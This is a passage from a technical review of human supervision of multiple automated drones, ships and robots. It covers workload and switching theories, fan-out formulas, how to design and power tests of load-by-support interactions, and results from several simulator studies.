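Strategy theories give more weight to what people choose to do. A busy overseer may skip checks, leave minor faults alone or finish one machine before looking at the rest. Response times can then hold steady while missed faults increase, and the interaction between workload and automated support can change with instructions, training or pay. Some observations fit this account well. Two participants in the robot experiment deliberately left more robots to correct themselves when they had many to oversee. Nehme found the reverse at low load, where people with only two vehicles gave themselves more tasks than the mission needed. A model with a fixed rate of requests cannot represent either behavior.

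The theories overlap, and an overseer may have a bottleneck, limited resources and a strategy for coping with both. Their predictions differ most clearly for an alert that only makes a problem quicker to read, so such an alert is worth testing at a new post before relying on it at peak load.

### The cost of switching between machines

An overseer who switches to another machine has to recall what it was doing and what is wrong with it. Scholtz, in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, used the time needed to acquire situation awareness, together with the time needed to intervene, to judge whether one person could control several vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to measure this reorientation separately but could not, because their software recorded when an overseer selected a drone, but the mouse movements did not show when the overseer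 had understood its situation. Their handling times therefore include reorientation.

In *Effects of automation and task load on task switching during human supervision*, Squire and Parasuraman (2010) had participants supervise a team of four or eight semi-autonomous robots in a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants were faster when they repeated the same task action than when they chose to switch to a different one. Switching took longer under high automation than under low automation, but the number of robots did not affect how much time switching added.

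Mitchell and colleagues had expected automation to have the opposite effect. They reasoned that an overseer with very little automation has to concentrate on each task, becomes less alert to other events, and so takes longer to switch. Squire and Parasuraman's result may mean that people who leave more to the automation have more to catch up on when they step in, but the switching times alone are not enough to confirm that.

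A simple resource theory does not easily explain why team size had no effect, since tracking eight robots should leave less attention for switching. A bottleneck that adds the same delay each time would fit better. But the participants decided when to switch, and those with eight robots may have avoided the switches that would have slowed them most.

A constant switching cost lengthens the handling time of every request that involves a switch, which delays machines more when requests are frequent. If each request in the earlier example took 20 seconds with support instead of 15, the mean time would rise by 10 seconds, from 20 to 30, at one request a minute and by 30 seconds, from 30 to 60, at two. Squire and Parasuraman's finding that load does not change the switching cost therefore does not imply that load and switching have additive effects on waits.

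Larger fleets may also require more switches, and the effect of some switches may depend on workload. *Adaptive Automation As A Task Switching And Task Congruence Challenge* (2011) found that turning automation on and off harmed performance when demand was high and helped when it was low. That experiment studied changes in automation, so it does not contradict the result about switching between machines.

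### Simulating an overseer who notices less when busy

*Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) combines these effects in a simulation that moves from event to event, such as a vehicle reaching its goal or the overseer finishing a task. The simulated overseer handles one request at a time, as in the queueing model, but takes longer to notice requests at some levels of utilisation. That relationship is based on an experiment with 74 people, in which high utilisation was associated with longer waits caused by inefficient attention. Including the relationship made the simulation reproduce the data and predict the effect of different vehicle teams more accurately.

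Nehme's thesis develops the same kind of model and appears to draw on the same experiment, so the two do not count as independent confirmation. The thesis gives more detail about the extra delay, which follows a U-shaped curve and, in the best-fitting version, is zero while utilisation is between 30% and 70%. Above that range, requests reach the simulated overseer later, so the overseer handles fewer of them and utilisation stops climbing. If real overseers behave this way, a manager who monitors only utilisation may see it level off at a tolerable figure and not notice that waiting is increasing.

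Nehme tested the model on an earlier experiment in which people supervised two, four, six or eight vehicles in a search-and-rescue mission, with or without decision support. With support, the vehicles could get their next goals without the overseer, who only had to identify cities on a map. Because this support removed some requests altogether, a designer would have to lower the arrival rate in the queueing formula as well as the handling time.

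Over 10,000 simulated trials, a version of the model without the extra delay predicted scores that were too high for four or more vehicles. The U-shaped curve corrected much of this error, though Nehme had chosen its height to fit the same data. With the curve included, every predicted score for operators with support fell within the 95% confidence interval of the real score. Without support, the predicted score was too low for two vehicles and slightly too high for eight. Both errors make the predicted drop in score from losing support grow less with load than the real drop did, so the model would have understated the interaction.

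Predicting how a new design would perform was harder than reproducing results from an old one. The model correctly predicted the effect of Nehme making the fleet less varied, but it was less accurate for a more varied fleet because people changed how long they spent on requests and how they moved between vehicles. Handling times from a quiet trial may therefore be wrong for a busy shift. It is safer to measure them in a mock-up at peak load, with and without support, before running a simulation.

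### How many machines one person can manage

Designers often want the answer as a number of machines. The fan-out formula, which Bahodi and colleagues used to choose their fleets of three and six, was originally meant for ground robots:

fan-out = (neglect time/interaction time) + 1.

Neglect time is how long a machine can run before its performance drops too far, and interaction time is how long the overseer needs to restore it. The formula for the most machines one overseer can handle is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one. For machines that run for three minutes between requests, it gives a limit of 13 machines if each interaction takes 15 seconds and 8.5 if each takes 24 seconds.

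These figures assume that the machines take turns perfectly. With 13 machines making requests at random, the limited-fleet model used earlier gives a mean time of 51 seconds from request to completion, more than three times the handling time. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the queue time and the unnoticed time to the bottom of the fraction:

corrected fan-out = neglect time/(interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

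In data from a four-drone simulation, including the time drones spent waiting for a human response reduced the overseer's predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the type of automated support. The reduction was smallest when the automation acted by itself unless the overseer vetoed it, but even then people lost time to problems they had not noticed.

The waiting time in the corrected formula depends on fleet size, which the formula is meant to calculate. A designer can therefore try successive fleet sizes and keep the largest that does not exceed the capacity the formula predicts for it. In the example, counting queue time but no unnoticed time, this gives seven machines with support and five without. The uncorrected formula gave 13 and eight.

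Algebraically, the corrected formula requires that, on average, no more than one machine needs attention at any moment. That standard may be too strict for lawnmowers and too lax for aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not as a prediction.

Published estimates of how many machines one person can handle vary widely. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one person controlled one to 12 aircraft or one to eight ground vehicles. More recently, research led by Coventry University concluded that one person can safely monitor up to five self-driving vehicles (Moran, 2025, *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor?*). Much of the variation comes from what the person has to do for each machine.

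Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, examined this difference in a series of studies with experienced military drone operators. They concluded that one operator could supervise up to 15 drones efficiently with moderate automation but could control only about three. Supervising meant monitoring the aircraft's health, such as the engine and the communication link, while controlling meant managing the mission and the payload, including the cameras. A health check is usually short and a mission takes sustained attention, so the fan-out formula would also predict a large gap.

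The supervision study began with five operators, each checking five drones against a paper list. The screen showed one drone's data at a time. Checking each drone took about five minutes, so a full round took about 25. Operators found the work exhausting within an hour and could not imagine adding a sixth drone. Porat and colleagues then displayed all the drones at once and marked each value as normal, a warning or a fault. A check now took two minutes, and operators detected most faults at an early stage, in about five seconds on average. Both times stayed the same when the number of drones doubled to ten.

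This is consistent with support that makes a search unnecessary, but Porat and colleagues did not test ten drones with the original display, so the interaction between display and number of drones cannot be estimated. The same five people took part in every condition, at least a month apart, and always used the improved displays later, so practice may account for some of the gain.

The new display helped much less when an operator had to find the source of a fault. This took 13 minutes on average with the paper list and no less with the marked values, whether there were five drones or ten. An overseer with 15 healthy drones may therefore have plenty of spare time but fall behind as soon as two or three develop faults that need diagnosis or a change of mission. A post with that many drones needs a second person who can take over the difficult cases.

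## Testing whether load and support interact

A designer can check the forecast from a queueing model or simulation by having people work at the post, or at a mock-up of it, under low and high load, each with and without support. This is a factorial design, an experiment that tests every combination of its factors. The robot experiment used this design, but its faults were evenly spaced and its sessions lasted only 2.5 minutes, so it is a poor template for testing whether operators can keep up at peak load.

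### Setting the conditions

The high load should match the worst period the post can realistically expect. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from trials with single robots that ten robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long waits can last. A designer with operating logs can replay the busiest hour, keeping its clusters of requests and adding the phone calls and other duties from that hour. The session must also last long enough for a queue to build, which took about half an hour in the earlier queueing example.

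The test needs at least two levels of support, and these should include the normal support and whatever would remain after the most likely failure. For example, if the alerts can fail while the map keeps working, overseers should still have the map at the reduced level.

The test should also include errors by the automation itself, because people monitor differently when support usually works. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* similarly describes users of imperfect decision-support software as least likely to catch its errors when it has been generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. A test that includes automation errors only in quiet sessions,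 or only in the first ten minutes, would miss the conditions in which those errors do the most harm.

These errors have to be rare. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that operators whose systems fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. No test can reproduce that rate, but an overseer who meets an error every five minutes will probably start checking everything. As a compromise, the designer can give each overseer a long run of correct alerts and then one missed alert or wrong recommendation. Half the overseers would meet this error late in a busy session, and the rest late in a quiet session. This design needs many people, because even if 30 overseers each face one missed alert and all of them catch the fault, overseers' true miss rate could still be almost 10%.

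The deadline should be based on the machine's situation, such as how long a drone can stay off course before it reaches a building. In a safety test, the clock should start when the fault begins. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), an experiment with a nursing robot, instead timed each failure from the moment an operator was told about it. This leaves out the time when the failure goes unnoticed, which an alert should shorten.

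Before the first session, the designer should write down the expected contrast and how to measure it. With a 60-second deadline, the earlier queueing model predicts that losing support raises the share of late responses from 5% to 22% under low load and from 14% to 61% under high load. These are increases of 17 and 47 percentage points, so the predicted contrast is 30 points. A written prediction stops the designer from trying one analysis after another until an interaction appears. The research methods blog Data Colada suspects that many published interactions arose that way.

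### The same overseers or separate groups

Experimenters can have every overseer work both with and without support (a within-subjects design, as in the robot experiment) or give each kind of support to a separate group (a between-subjects design). A within-subjects design needs fewer participants, but earlier sessions can affect later ones. *Within-Subjects Designs* (Greenwald, 1976) discusses three such effects: practice, sensitisation (people notice what the experimenter is changing and react to it) and carry-over from one condition into the next.

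Practice effects can last longer than a study's designer expects. In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023), the performance of people operating a robot had not plateaued after five trials and about 75 minutes, so a short warm-up will not remove the practice effect.

Overseers' monitoring habits are a likely source of carry-over between sessions. Overseers who start with alerts may keep looking at the alert list after the alerts are gone. Those who start without alerts learn to scan the map and may keep doing so once alerts are added. Varying the order of the sessions cancels these effects only if they are equal on average.

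Suppose the true effect of losing alerts is to add 10 seconds. People who had alerts first take another 6 seconds in their second session because they have stopped scanning, while the scanning habit makes no difference to people who get alerts second. The two groups then differ by 10 seconds in the first session and 16 in the second, so pooling the sessions gives an estimate of 13. The 3-second error is half the difference between the two groups' average carry-over effects. In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) derive this rule for any two-period experiment of this kind.

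Carry-over can also create a false interaction. If the habit of relying on alerts adds 2 seconds in quiet periods and 6 in busy ones, the estimated delays from losing alerts are 11 and 13 seconds, although the true delay is 10 in both. The contrast appears to be 2 seconds when it is zero.

Researchers often test for carry-over and pool the sessions if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that this test generally has less power than a test of the treatment effect using only the first period, so failing to find carry-over is a weak reason to pool. They recommend explaining in advance why carry-over should be equal and reporting how large a difference in carry-over would overturn the conclusion. The first period alone is still a valid between-subjects experiment.

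Greenwald argues that the best design depends on the setting where the results will apply. If the designer wants to know what happens when alerts fail during a shift, every overseer should train with alerts and then lose them without notice, because the monitoring habit is part of the effect being measured. If the designer is choosing between two kinds of support, separate groups should each train on one kind until their times stop improving. Load can still vary within each person, because real overseers also move between quiet and busy periods.

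### Testing the contrast directly

Testing for an interaction requires estimating how much the effect of losing support differs between loads, which separate significance tests at each load do not do. Suppose losing support adds 4 seconds in quiet periods and 6 in busy ones, each with a standard error of 2.5 seconds. The busy-period effect is statistically significant (*p* = 0.02) and the quiet-period effect is not (*p* = 0.11), but they differ by only 2 seconds. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is √(2.5² + 2.5²) = 3.5 seconds, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −4.9 to 8.9 seconds. The data are therefore compatible with an effect that is larger, smaller or the same in busy periods.

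This mistake is common. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles in leading journals and found 157 that compared effects in a way that could lead to it. Of those, 79 contained it at least once. An extreme case would be two effects with *p*-values of 0.049 and 0.051, which fall on opposite sides of the usual threshold but provide almost equally strong evidence.

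The direct test for a within-subjects design needs only one number per person, as Langenberg, Janczyk and colleagues (2022) explain in *A tutorial on using the paired t test for power calculations*. For example, an overseer takes 12 seconds with support and 18 without it in quiet periods, and 16 and 30 seconds in busy ones. Losing support costs this person 6 seconds under low load and 14 under high load, so the contrast score is 8 seconds. If 16 overseers have an average score of 6 seconds with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 10/√16 = 2.5 seconds. The 95% confidence interval is

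6 ± 2.13 × 2.5 = 0.7 to 11.3 seconds,

where 2.13 comes from the *t* distribution for a sample of 16. The interval excludes zero, so the test supports an interaction, although the size of the interaction remains very uncertain. When separate groups get different support, the designer can calculate how much high load slows each person and compare the group averages with a two-sample *t* test.

An interval that includes zero does not prove that the losses add. An interval from −1 to 3 seconds rules out a large interaction, but one from −10 to 30 seconds leaves the designer knowing very little. It is more useful to check whether the interval excludes every contrast large enough to make overseers miss the deadline.

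### Choosing the scale

The same response times can show an interaction on one scale and none on another. Suppose overseers at one post typically respond in 10 seconds with support and 20 without it in quiet periods, and in 20 and 40 seconds in busy ones. At a second post, as in the queueing example, they take 20 and 40 seconds in quiet periods, and 30 and 120 in busy ones.

| Cost of losing support | First post, low load | First post, high load | Second post, low load | Second post, high load |
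|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra seconds | 10 | 20 | 20 | 90 |
| Time multiplied by | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Speed lost (60/seconds) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so the first post has an interaction in seconds but not in log seconds. The second post has an interaction on both scales but none in speed, because speed in the queueing model is the overseer's spare capacity, and losing support reduces that by the same amount at either load. At the first post, the interaction reverses when measured as speed, since losing support reduces speed less under high load.

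In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) raised this problem in research on memory. Psychologists use the share of correct answers to study something they cannot observe, such as the state of a memory, but the two may not change in proportion. Loftus argued that psychologists must specify how the measure relates to the unobserved quantity before they interpret an interaction.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction removable if a change of scale that preserves the order of the values can eliminate it. The interactions at both posts are removable. A crossover interaction, such as support speeding overseers up in quiet periods and slowing them down in busy ones, is not removable because the reversal remains in seconds, logarithms or any other scale that preserves order. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined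 66 significant two-by-two interactions from one year of a psychology journal and classified only four as clearly non-removable. *Buy three but get only two* argues that researchers can never safely interpret the smallest of the three effects (the two main effects and the interaction), so the warning applies to main effects too.

These warnings matter less for a safety deadline, because the designer need not infer a hidden mental process. Wagenmakers and colleagues explicitly accept interactions interpreted only as statements about the observed data. Seconds therefore remain the right scale for measuring how much of the safety margin a delay uses.

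With a fixed deadline, the share of events handled in time is even more relevant, since 61 seconds is too late if the limit is 60. But conclusions about interaction can also depend on the scale used to compare shares. In the queueing prediction, losing support multiplies the share of late responses by about 4.5 at either load, so there is no interaction in ratios. There is an interaction in differences, because the share rises by 17 percentage points in quiet periods and 47 in busy ones. Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* shows a similar conflict with simulated data on a staff mentoring programme. Mentoring cut resignations by 3.4 percentage points among remote workers and 13.9 points among on-site workers, but on the logit scale used in logistic regression, the effect was larger for remote workers.

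Rohrer and Arslan conclude that the right scale depends on the decision. A designer deciding whether a post is safe needs to know how many more events will be late, and percentage points show this directly, as 17 or 47 more in every 100. If the analysis uses logistic regression, the designer should convert the results back into percentages of late events before judging the interaction.

### How many overseers the test needs

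Detecting an interaction usually takes far more people than detecting an average effect. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) derives this for a between-subjects design with *N* people divided equally among four conditions. Suppose response times have the same standard deviation, σ, in each condition. The average cost of losing support compares one half of the people with the other, so its standard error is

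√(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*.

The contrast combines four averages, each from a quarter of the people, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*.

The contrast's standard error is twice that of the average effect. If the contrast is also half the size of the average effect, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the contrast as reliably as the average effect takes 4² = 16 times as many people. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting the contrast, and when it did, it would overestimate the contrast more than threefold on average.

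The number 16 applies only if the contrast is half the average effect. In the robot experiment, the average effect of losing warnings was about 1.6 seconds and the contrast was about 1.1. If those were the true values, a between-subjects version would need about nine times as many people to detect the contrast as to detect the average effect. If the contrast were twice the average effect, detecting either one would take the same number of people.

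The sample needed to test an interaction can be impractically large. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* lists 664 people to detect an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations and 10,624 to detect one of 0.15. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* gives recommendations for 12 types of interaction, because the required number depends on whether one factor weakens, removes or reverses the effect of the other.

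The 16-fold rule does not carry over to within-subjects designs, because each person provides both costs of losing support. The precision of the contrast then depends on how those costs vary together. If the costs vary equally across people at both loads and have a correlation of *r*, then

variance of the contrast/variance of the average cost = 4(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*).

When *r* is zero, the standard error of the contrast is still twice as large, and the multiple is still 16 for a contrast half the size. In the simplified examples that Langenberg and colleagues use, every pair of conditions has the same correlation, so *r* is zero. But people who lose a lot of time without support in quiet periods may also lose a lot in busy ones, which would make *r* positive. If *r* is 0.6, the standard errors are equal and the multiple falls to four. If *r* is negative, the multiple rises above 16.

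The number of people needed also depends on how strongly people's response times correlate across conditions. Langenberg and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a 58-millisecond interaction in a laboratory task requires 19 people if the correlation is 0.8, and 70 if it is 0.2. For an oversight post, a pilot can provide a rough standard deviation for the contrast scores. If the standard deviation is 10 seconds and the expected contrast is 6 seconds, the test would need about 24 overseers.

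Adding more events per person cannot replace adding more people. Forty faults handled by one overseer mostly show how that overseer works, and they are not independent, since one long delay can hold up the next several requests.

### Late, missed and wrong responses

Average response times usually leave out faults that nobody handled, as they did in the robot experiment. Suppose each machine shuts down 60 seconds after a fault unless someone handles it. With support, busy overseers handle all 100 faults in an average of 22 seconds. Without support, they handle only 70, in an average of 20 seconds, and the other 30 machines shut down. If we compared only the averages, overseers would seem 2 seconds faster without support.

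Statisticians call the 30 missing times censored, because the data show only that each would have been longer than 60 seconds. Entering them as exactly 60 would still make the average too low. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can include them correctly. A simpler solution is to report the share of all faults handled before the deadline, which is 100% with support and 70% without. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that many researchers treat either a miss or a late response as a sign of complacency, so it also makes sense to count the two together. The session should continue until the last fault's deadline has passed, so that ending it does not cut off more responses.

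The share of deadlines met cannot go above 100% or below zero, so it can hide differences. If overseers in quiet periods meet the deadline 99% of the time with or without support, losing support appears to have no effect, even if the typical response has slowed from 10 seconds to 40. That slowdown may cause missed deadlines at a slightly higher load. Support can also appear to have no effect when overseers are so overloaded that they miss nearly every deadline with or without it. Adding an intermediate load and recording response times as well as shares makes both problems easier to see.

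Overseers under pressure may also respond faster by being less careful. In the decision model that Wagenmakers and colleagues describe, people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold, and a lower threshold makes them faster but less accurate. An overseer with many requests waiting might approve recommendations without reading them. If busy overseers answer 95% of requests in time but get a fifth of those answers wrong, they handle only 76% of all requests correctly. The test must include some wrong recommendations, or an overseer who approves everything will get a perfect score.

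Effort ratings are useful but cannot be used to decide whether a post passes, as the interviews in the robot experiment showed. Overseers may also meet every deadline by working harder than they can sustain for a whole shift. If performance is good but reported effort is very high, the designer should repeat the test with longer sessions.

### A pass-or-fail protocol

1. Set the deadline from the machine's safety margin, and start the clock when the fault begins. Decide what share of events overseers must handle correctly in time, such as 90%.
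2. Choose a realistic peak, a quiet period and an intermediate load. Cross them with normal support and the support that would remain after a likely failure.
3. Write down the expected share for each condition and the expected contrast in percentage points. Use a pilot to estimate how many overseers the test needs.
4. Train overseers until their performance levels off. If support could fail without notice in real use, remove it without notice in the test.
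5. Count missed, late and wrong responses as failures. Report automation errors separately, because a few of them will hardly change the overall share.
6. Calculate the share for each overseer, then the average and its 95% confidence interval for each condition. A condition passes only if the whole interval is above the required share.

Suppose that in quiet periods, 20 overseers handle 98% of events in time with support and 95% without it. At peak load, they handle 96% with support (interval 94% to 98%) and 88% without it (interval 83% to 93%). If the requirement is 90%, the post passes at peak load only with support.

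The contrast is (96 − 88) − (98 − 95) = 5 percentage points, so a test in quiet periods alone would have underestimated the harm from losing support at peak load. But a post should not be judged on the contrast alone, because one that handled only 70% of events in every condition would have a contrast of zero and still be unsafe. In this example, the post's operator needs a way to reduce the load or bring in another overseer as soon as support fails.

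## Results from drones, ships, road vehicles and robots

Seven studies of drones, ships, road vehicles and robots are relevant to whether automated help matters more when the overseer is busier. Five varied both workload and some form of help, and three of those report a test of the interaction. Two found no significant interaction. In the third, help made a simple task feel easier but not a complex one, the opposite of what Bahodi and colleagues' response times suggest. The studies differ so much in what they varied and measured that counting them for and against an interaction would be misleading.

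### Four drones with four kinds of support

Mitchell and colleagues divided a machine's wait into unnoticed, queue and handling time, and ran an experiment to measure all three. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones that flew to their targets by themselves. At each target, the drone had to arm and fire its weapon within a 30-second window. The overseer also had to change routes when the plan changed, keep the drones out of threat areas and answer questions in a chat window. Nine of the 12 were air force officers or officer trainees, and everyone trained for at least 90 minutes.

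Three people worked with each of four kinds of support:

- a table listing each drone's schedule
- a coloured timeline of the same schedule
- a predictive timeline, which also marked periods when the overseer was likely to be overloaded and recommended ways to relieve them
- a veto system, which had the timeline and also armed and fired automatically, giving the overseer up to 30 seconds to stop each action.

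Each participant worked through two half-hour sessions with 19 targets each. The slow session had seven changes to the plan, such as a new target, a new threat or a drone failure, and the busy session had 13. The changes came about three minutes apart in the slow session, but two or three sometimes came within a minute in the busy one. High load therefore meant bursts of requests, unlike in the robot experiment.

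The busy session lowered scores and lengthened waits. Across both sessions, at least one drone was waiting for the overseer for an average of 346 of the 1,800 seconds, but this ranged from 31 to 890 seconds. The make-up of the waiting also changed:

| Share of waiting time | Seven changes | 13 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed | 63% | 72% |
| Queue | 5% | 11% |
| Handling | 32% | 17% |

The queue's share and the unnoticed share both rose, but only the queue's rise was significant. Handling time itself did not change significantly, so its share shrank mainly because the other two parts grew. A model that included only queue and handling time would have left out most of the waiting at this post.

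The unnoticed share is probably too high, though. Mitchell and colleagues counted a wait as handling time if the overseer was attending to that drone, as queue time if the overseer turned to it promptly after finishing with another, and as unnoticed time otherwise. Unnoticed time would therefore include waits where the overseer saw that a drone was waiting but decided to leave it for a while, and better alerts could not remove those waits.

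Mitchell and colleagues found no significant interactions in performance, waiting time, situation awareness or workload. But they had only three people per kind of support, so the effect of a busy session would have had to differ between two kinds by almost two standard deviations to reach significance. They also converted waiting times to logarithms or square roots before analysing them, so their tests could have missed an interaction in the waiting times as measured in seconds.

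In the slow session, scores did not differ significantly between the kinds of support, but in the busy session, people with the predictive timeline scored significantly lower than people with the veto system and had the longest total waits of any group. These comparisons between individual conditions are weak evidence of an interaction, because Mitchell and colleagues chose several of them after seeing the graphs. The result is still worth taking seriously because the researchers also observed participants' behavior, which suggested a cause.

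### How a forecast of busy periods made them worse

People with the predictive timeline could see problems many minutes ahead, and they tried to prevent them by asking for targets' deadlines to be moved, which they did more often than the other groups. Headquarters was unlikely to approve a late request, but participants often kept asking until the last moment while other drones waited. They also rarely considered how moving one deadline would affect the drone's later targets. Mitchell and colleagues describe this behaviour as trying to optimise the whole schedule when participants only had time to deal with the next few minutes.

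People with the table used such requests only for deadlines they were about to miss. The table made it hard to compare the drones' schedules, so these participants had little reason to try anything more ambitious, and their scores stayed higher than expected.

Handling, one part of a drone's wait, took significantly less time with the predictive timeline or the veto system than with the table or the plain timeline. But in the busy session, drones spent more time in the queue with the predictive timeline than with the veto system. Support can therefore reduce the handling time of each request and still increase time in the queue if it gives the overseer extra things to do. A test that measured only handling time would miss this effect.

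Both timelines also drew attention away from the map. Many participants who had a timeline hardly looked at the map and flew drones straight through threat areas. Some tried to fire because the timeline showed a target was due, then found the drone circling a different target. Participants with the table had to compare its times with a clock on the map screen, so they kept looking at both the table and the map.

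Mitchell and colleagues think the poor result may be specific to their design, which did not limit how many busy periods it marked or show how uncertain the forecasts were. A tool that marked only the next problem might do better. The experiment therefore shows one way support can fail at peak load, but it does not show that forecasts always do harm.

### A quiet session that was not quiet

The participants who had only the table may help to explain why the tests found no interaction. Their rated workload, the time that changes went unnoticed and their delay in answering chat questions did not rise significantly from the slow session to the busy one. The evidence is weak because the group had only three people. Mitchell and colleagues plausibly suggested that these participants scanned the table constantly, even when few changes came, because it did not make changes easy to see. In the slow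 session, they already took longer than every other group to answer chat questions.

If losing support fills the overseer's time even under low load, it can do little more harm under high load, so the measured effect of support will be similar at both loads. A designer could then wrongly conclude that support helps equally at every load, because the test never included a quiet period. Before comparing the conditions, the designer should check that unsupported overseers have time to spare under low load.

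In Mitchell and colleagues' study, participants were clearly overwhelmed only in the busy session, and they coped in two ways. One participant lost track of a drone, which circled a target for over seven minutes and missed its remaining three targets, but kept two of the other drones close to the plan. Another left a drone circling for nearly five minutes, then tried to save its later targets while controlling the other three. That participant left a second drone idle and sent it through a threat area, and missed targets with the other two. The participant did much better with those three drones after giving up on the first.

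An average wait doesn't show this difference, because one drone that waits a long time can add as many seconds to the total as four that each wait a shorter time. If every machine has its own deadline, as aircraft and road vehicles usually do, a test should also report the longest time any machine waited.

### Fast responses and wrong targets

People with the veto system had the shortest total waits and the highest situation awareness ratings, which the experimenters based on the participants' actions. In the busy session they also scored higher than people with the predictive timeline. But some of them let the system destroy targets that headquarters had removed from the plan.

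Across all four groups, participants destroyed eight such targets, one in the slow session and seven in the busy one. Each person nominally had two chances to make this error in the slow session and three in the busy one, so the error rate rose from about 4% to 19%. People with the table made the most errors, and people with the veto system made more than those with either timeline. But these differences were not significant, and eight errors are too few to rank the kinds of support.

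Mitchell and colleagues blame complacency for the errors with the veto system. Participants correctly stopped the automation 13 times but used the veto button in only five of those cases. In the other eight, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that participants saw planning as their own job and firing as the system's.

A wrong shot takes about ten seconds, so it adds very little to the measured waiting time. The veto system would have looked safer than it was if it had been judged only by how long drones waited.

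### More ships or robots, with and without help

Mitchell and colleagues kept the number of drones at four. In Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, the number of machines varied as well. They asked 32 people to supervise simulated ships and varied five factors:

- one ship or three
- 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event
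- a decision support system or none
- five or 30 minutes of passive monitoring beforehand
- participants who were ship navigators or video game players.

Each participant dealt with two events. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control, which removes most of the time a problem would otherwise go unnoticed. In the second, the participant had to detect the problem without help and then take over. The handover always came first, so participants may have been more alert or more practised when the takeover came.

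Participants performed worse with three ships, with only 20 seconds available, and without decision support. They were more bored after the long wait, but this had only minor effects on performance. Navigators and gamers did about equally well.

In their summary of the results, Veitch and colleagues report these effects separately and do not say whether losing decision support mattered more with three ships than with one. An earlier version, *Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and Cheng, 2023), did include combined effects. Skill influenced performance in combination with the number of ships and decision support, and gamers had the advantage. The effect of monitoring time depended on the time available. The 2024 version's summary includes neither finding, so neither is a firm basis for design.

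Each participant probably had a different combination of conditions, since five factors with two levels each have 32 combinations and there were 32 participants. This design works well for estimating the five separate effects, but it puts only eight people in each of the four conditions used to test the interaction between the number of ships and decision support. The interaction contrast would need to be about 1.4 standard deviations to reach significance. The experiment shows that more ships and less support are each harmful, but not whether the two effects add.

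The two time limits also illustrate how decision support may look unnecessary in tests with slow events but be essential for fast ones, even if losing it always adds the same delay. Suppose that losing support adds 15 seconds to a response that usually takes 15. The response then takes 30 seconds, which meets a 60-second limit but misses a 20-second one.

In *RoboLeader*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2010) varied both the number of ground robots and the support their overseers received. Thirty people looked for insurgents and roadside bombs in video from four or eight simulated robots. One group had help from RoboLeader, a software agent that planned new routes when a robot's path was blocked, a new area became urgent or a vehicle broke down. The overseer could accept or change each route.

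Participants found significantly fewer targets and reported a higher workload with eight robots than with four. RoboLeader shortened missions by about 13% but did not significantly change how many targets people found. Chen and colleagues started with route planning, citing a 2009 review in which Wang, Lewis, Velagapudi and others recommended automating navigation before target recognition for large robot teams.

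The abstract reports the effects of fleet size and RoboLeader separately, but not whether they interacted. Still, the pattern suggests that RoboLeader relieved overseers of a different task from the one that extra robots made harder. With more robots, people had more video to search, and RoboLeader planned routes but did not search video. It could have freed time for the search, but the number of targets found does not clearly show that it did. Either route planning had taken little of the overseers' time, or they spent the time they saved on something else.

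The 13% saving does not show that overseers responded faster either, because mission time includes the robots' driving time, which better routes can shorten.

### When the task gets harder

Workload can also rise because a single machine has a harder job. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues, 2021), 20 people guided a robot with a camera and a screen through a mock apartment. In the simple task, they found the resident (played by a humanoid robot), exchanged greetings and drove back. In the complex task, they checked the front door, the kitchen tap, the floor and a charger, among other things. Each participant did both tasks in two modes. In one, they steered the robot and it slowed down near obstacles. In the other, they chose a destination and the robot drove there.

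Participants rated six aspects of workload from 1 to 5. Olatunji and colleagues report significant interactions for four of them. Subtracting the mean ratings gives the cost of losing autonomous driving in each task and the interaction contrast:

| Cost of losing autonomous driving | Simple task | Complex task | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| More frustration | 0.53 | −0.57 | −1.10 |
| Lower rating of own success | 0.58 | −0.34 | −0.92 |
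| More physical demand | 0.52 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| More mental demand | 0.47 | 0.04 | −0.43 |

In the simple task, participants gave better ratings on all four scales when the robot drove itself. In the complex task, they felt more frustrated and less successful when it did. This is the crossover pattern, which rescaling the ratings cannot remove. The result for mental demand is doubtful because the reported *F*(1, 73) = 1.589 would give a *p*-value of about 0.21, not the reported 0.009. The other three tests are consistent with their *p*-values.

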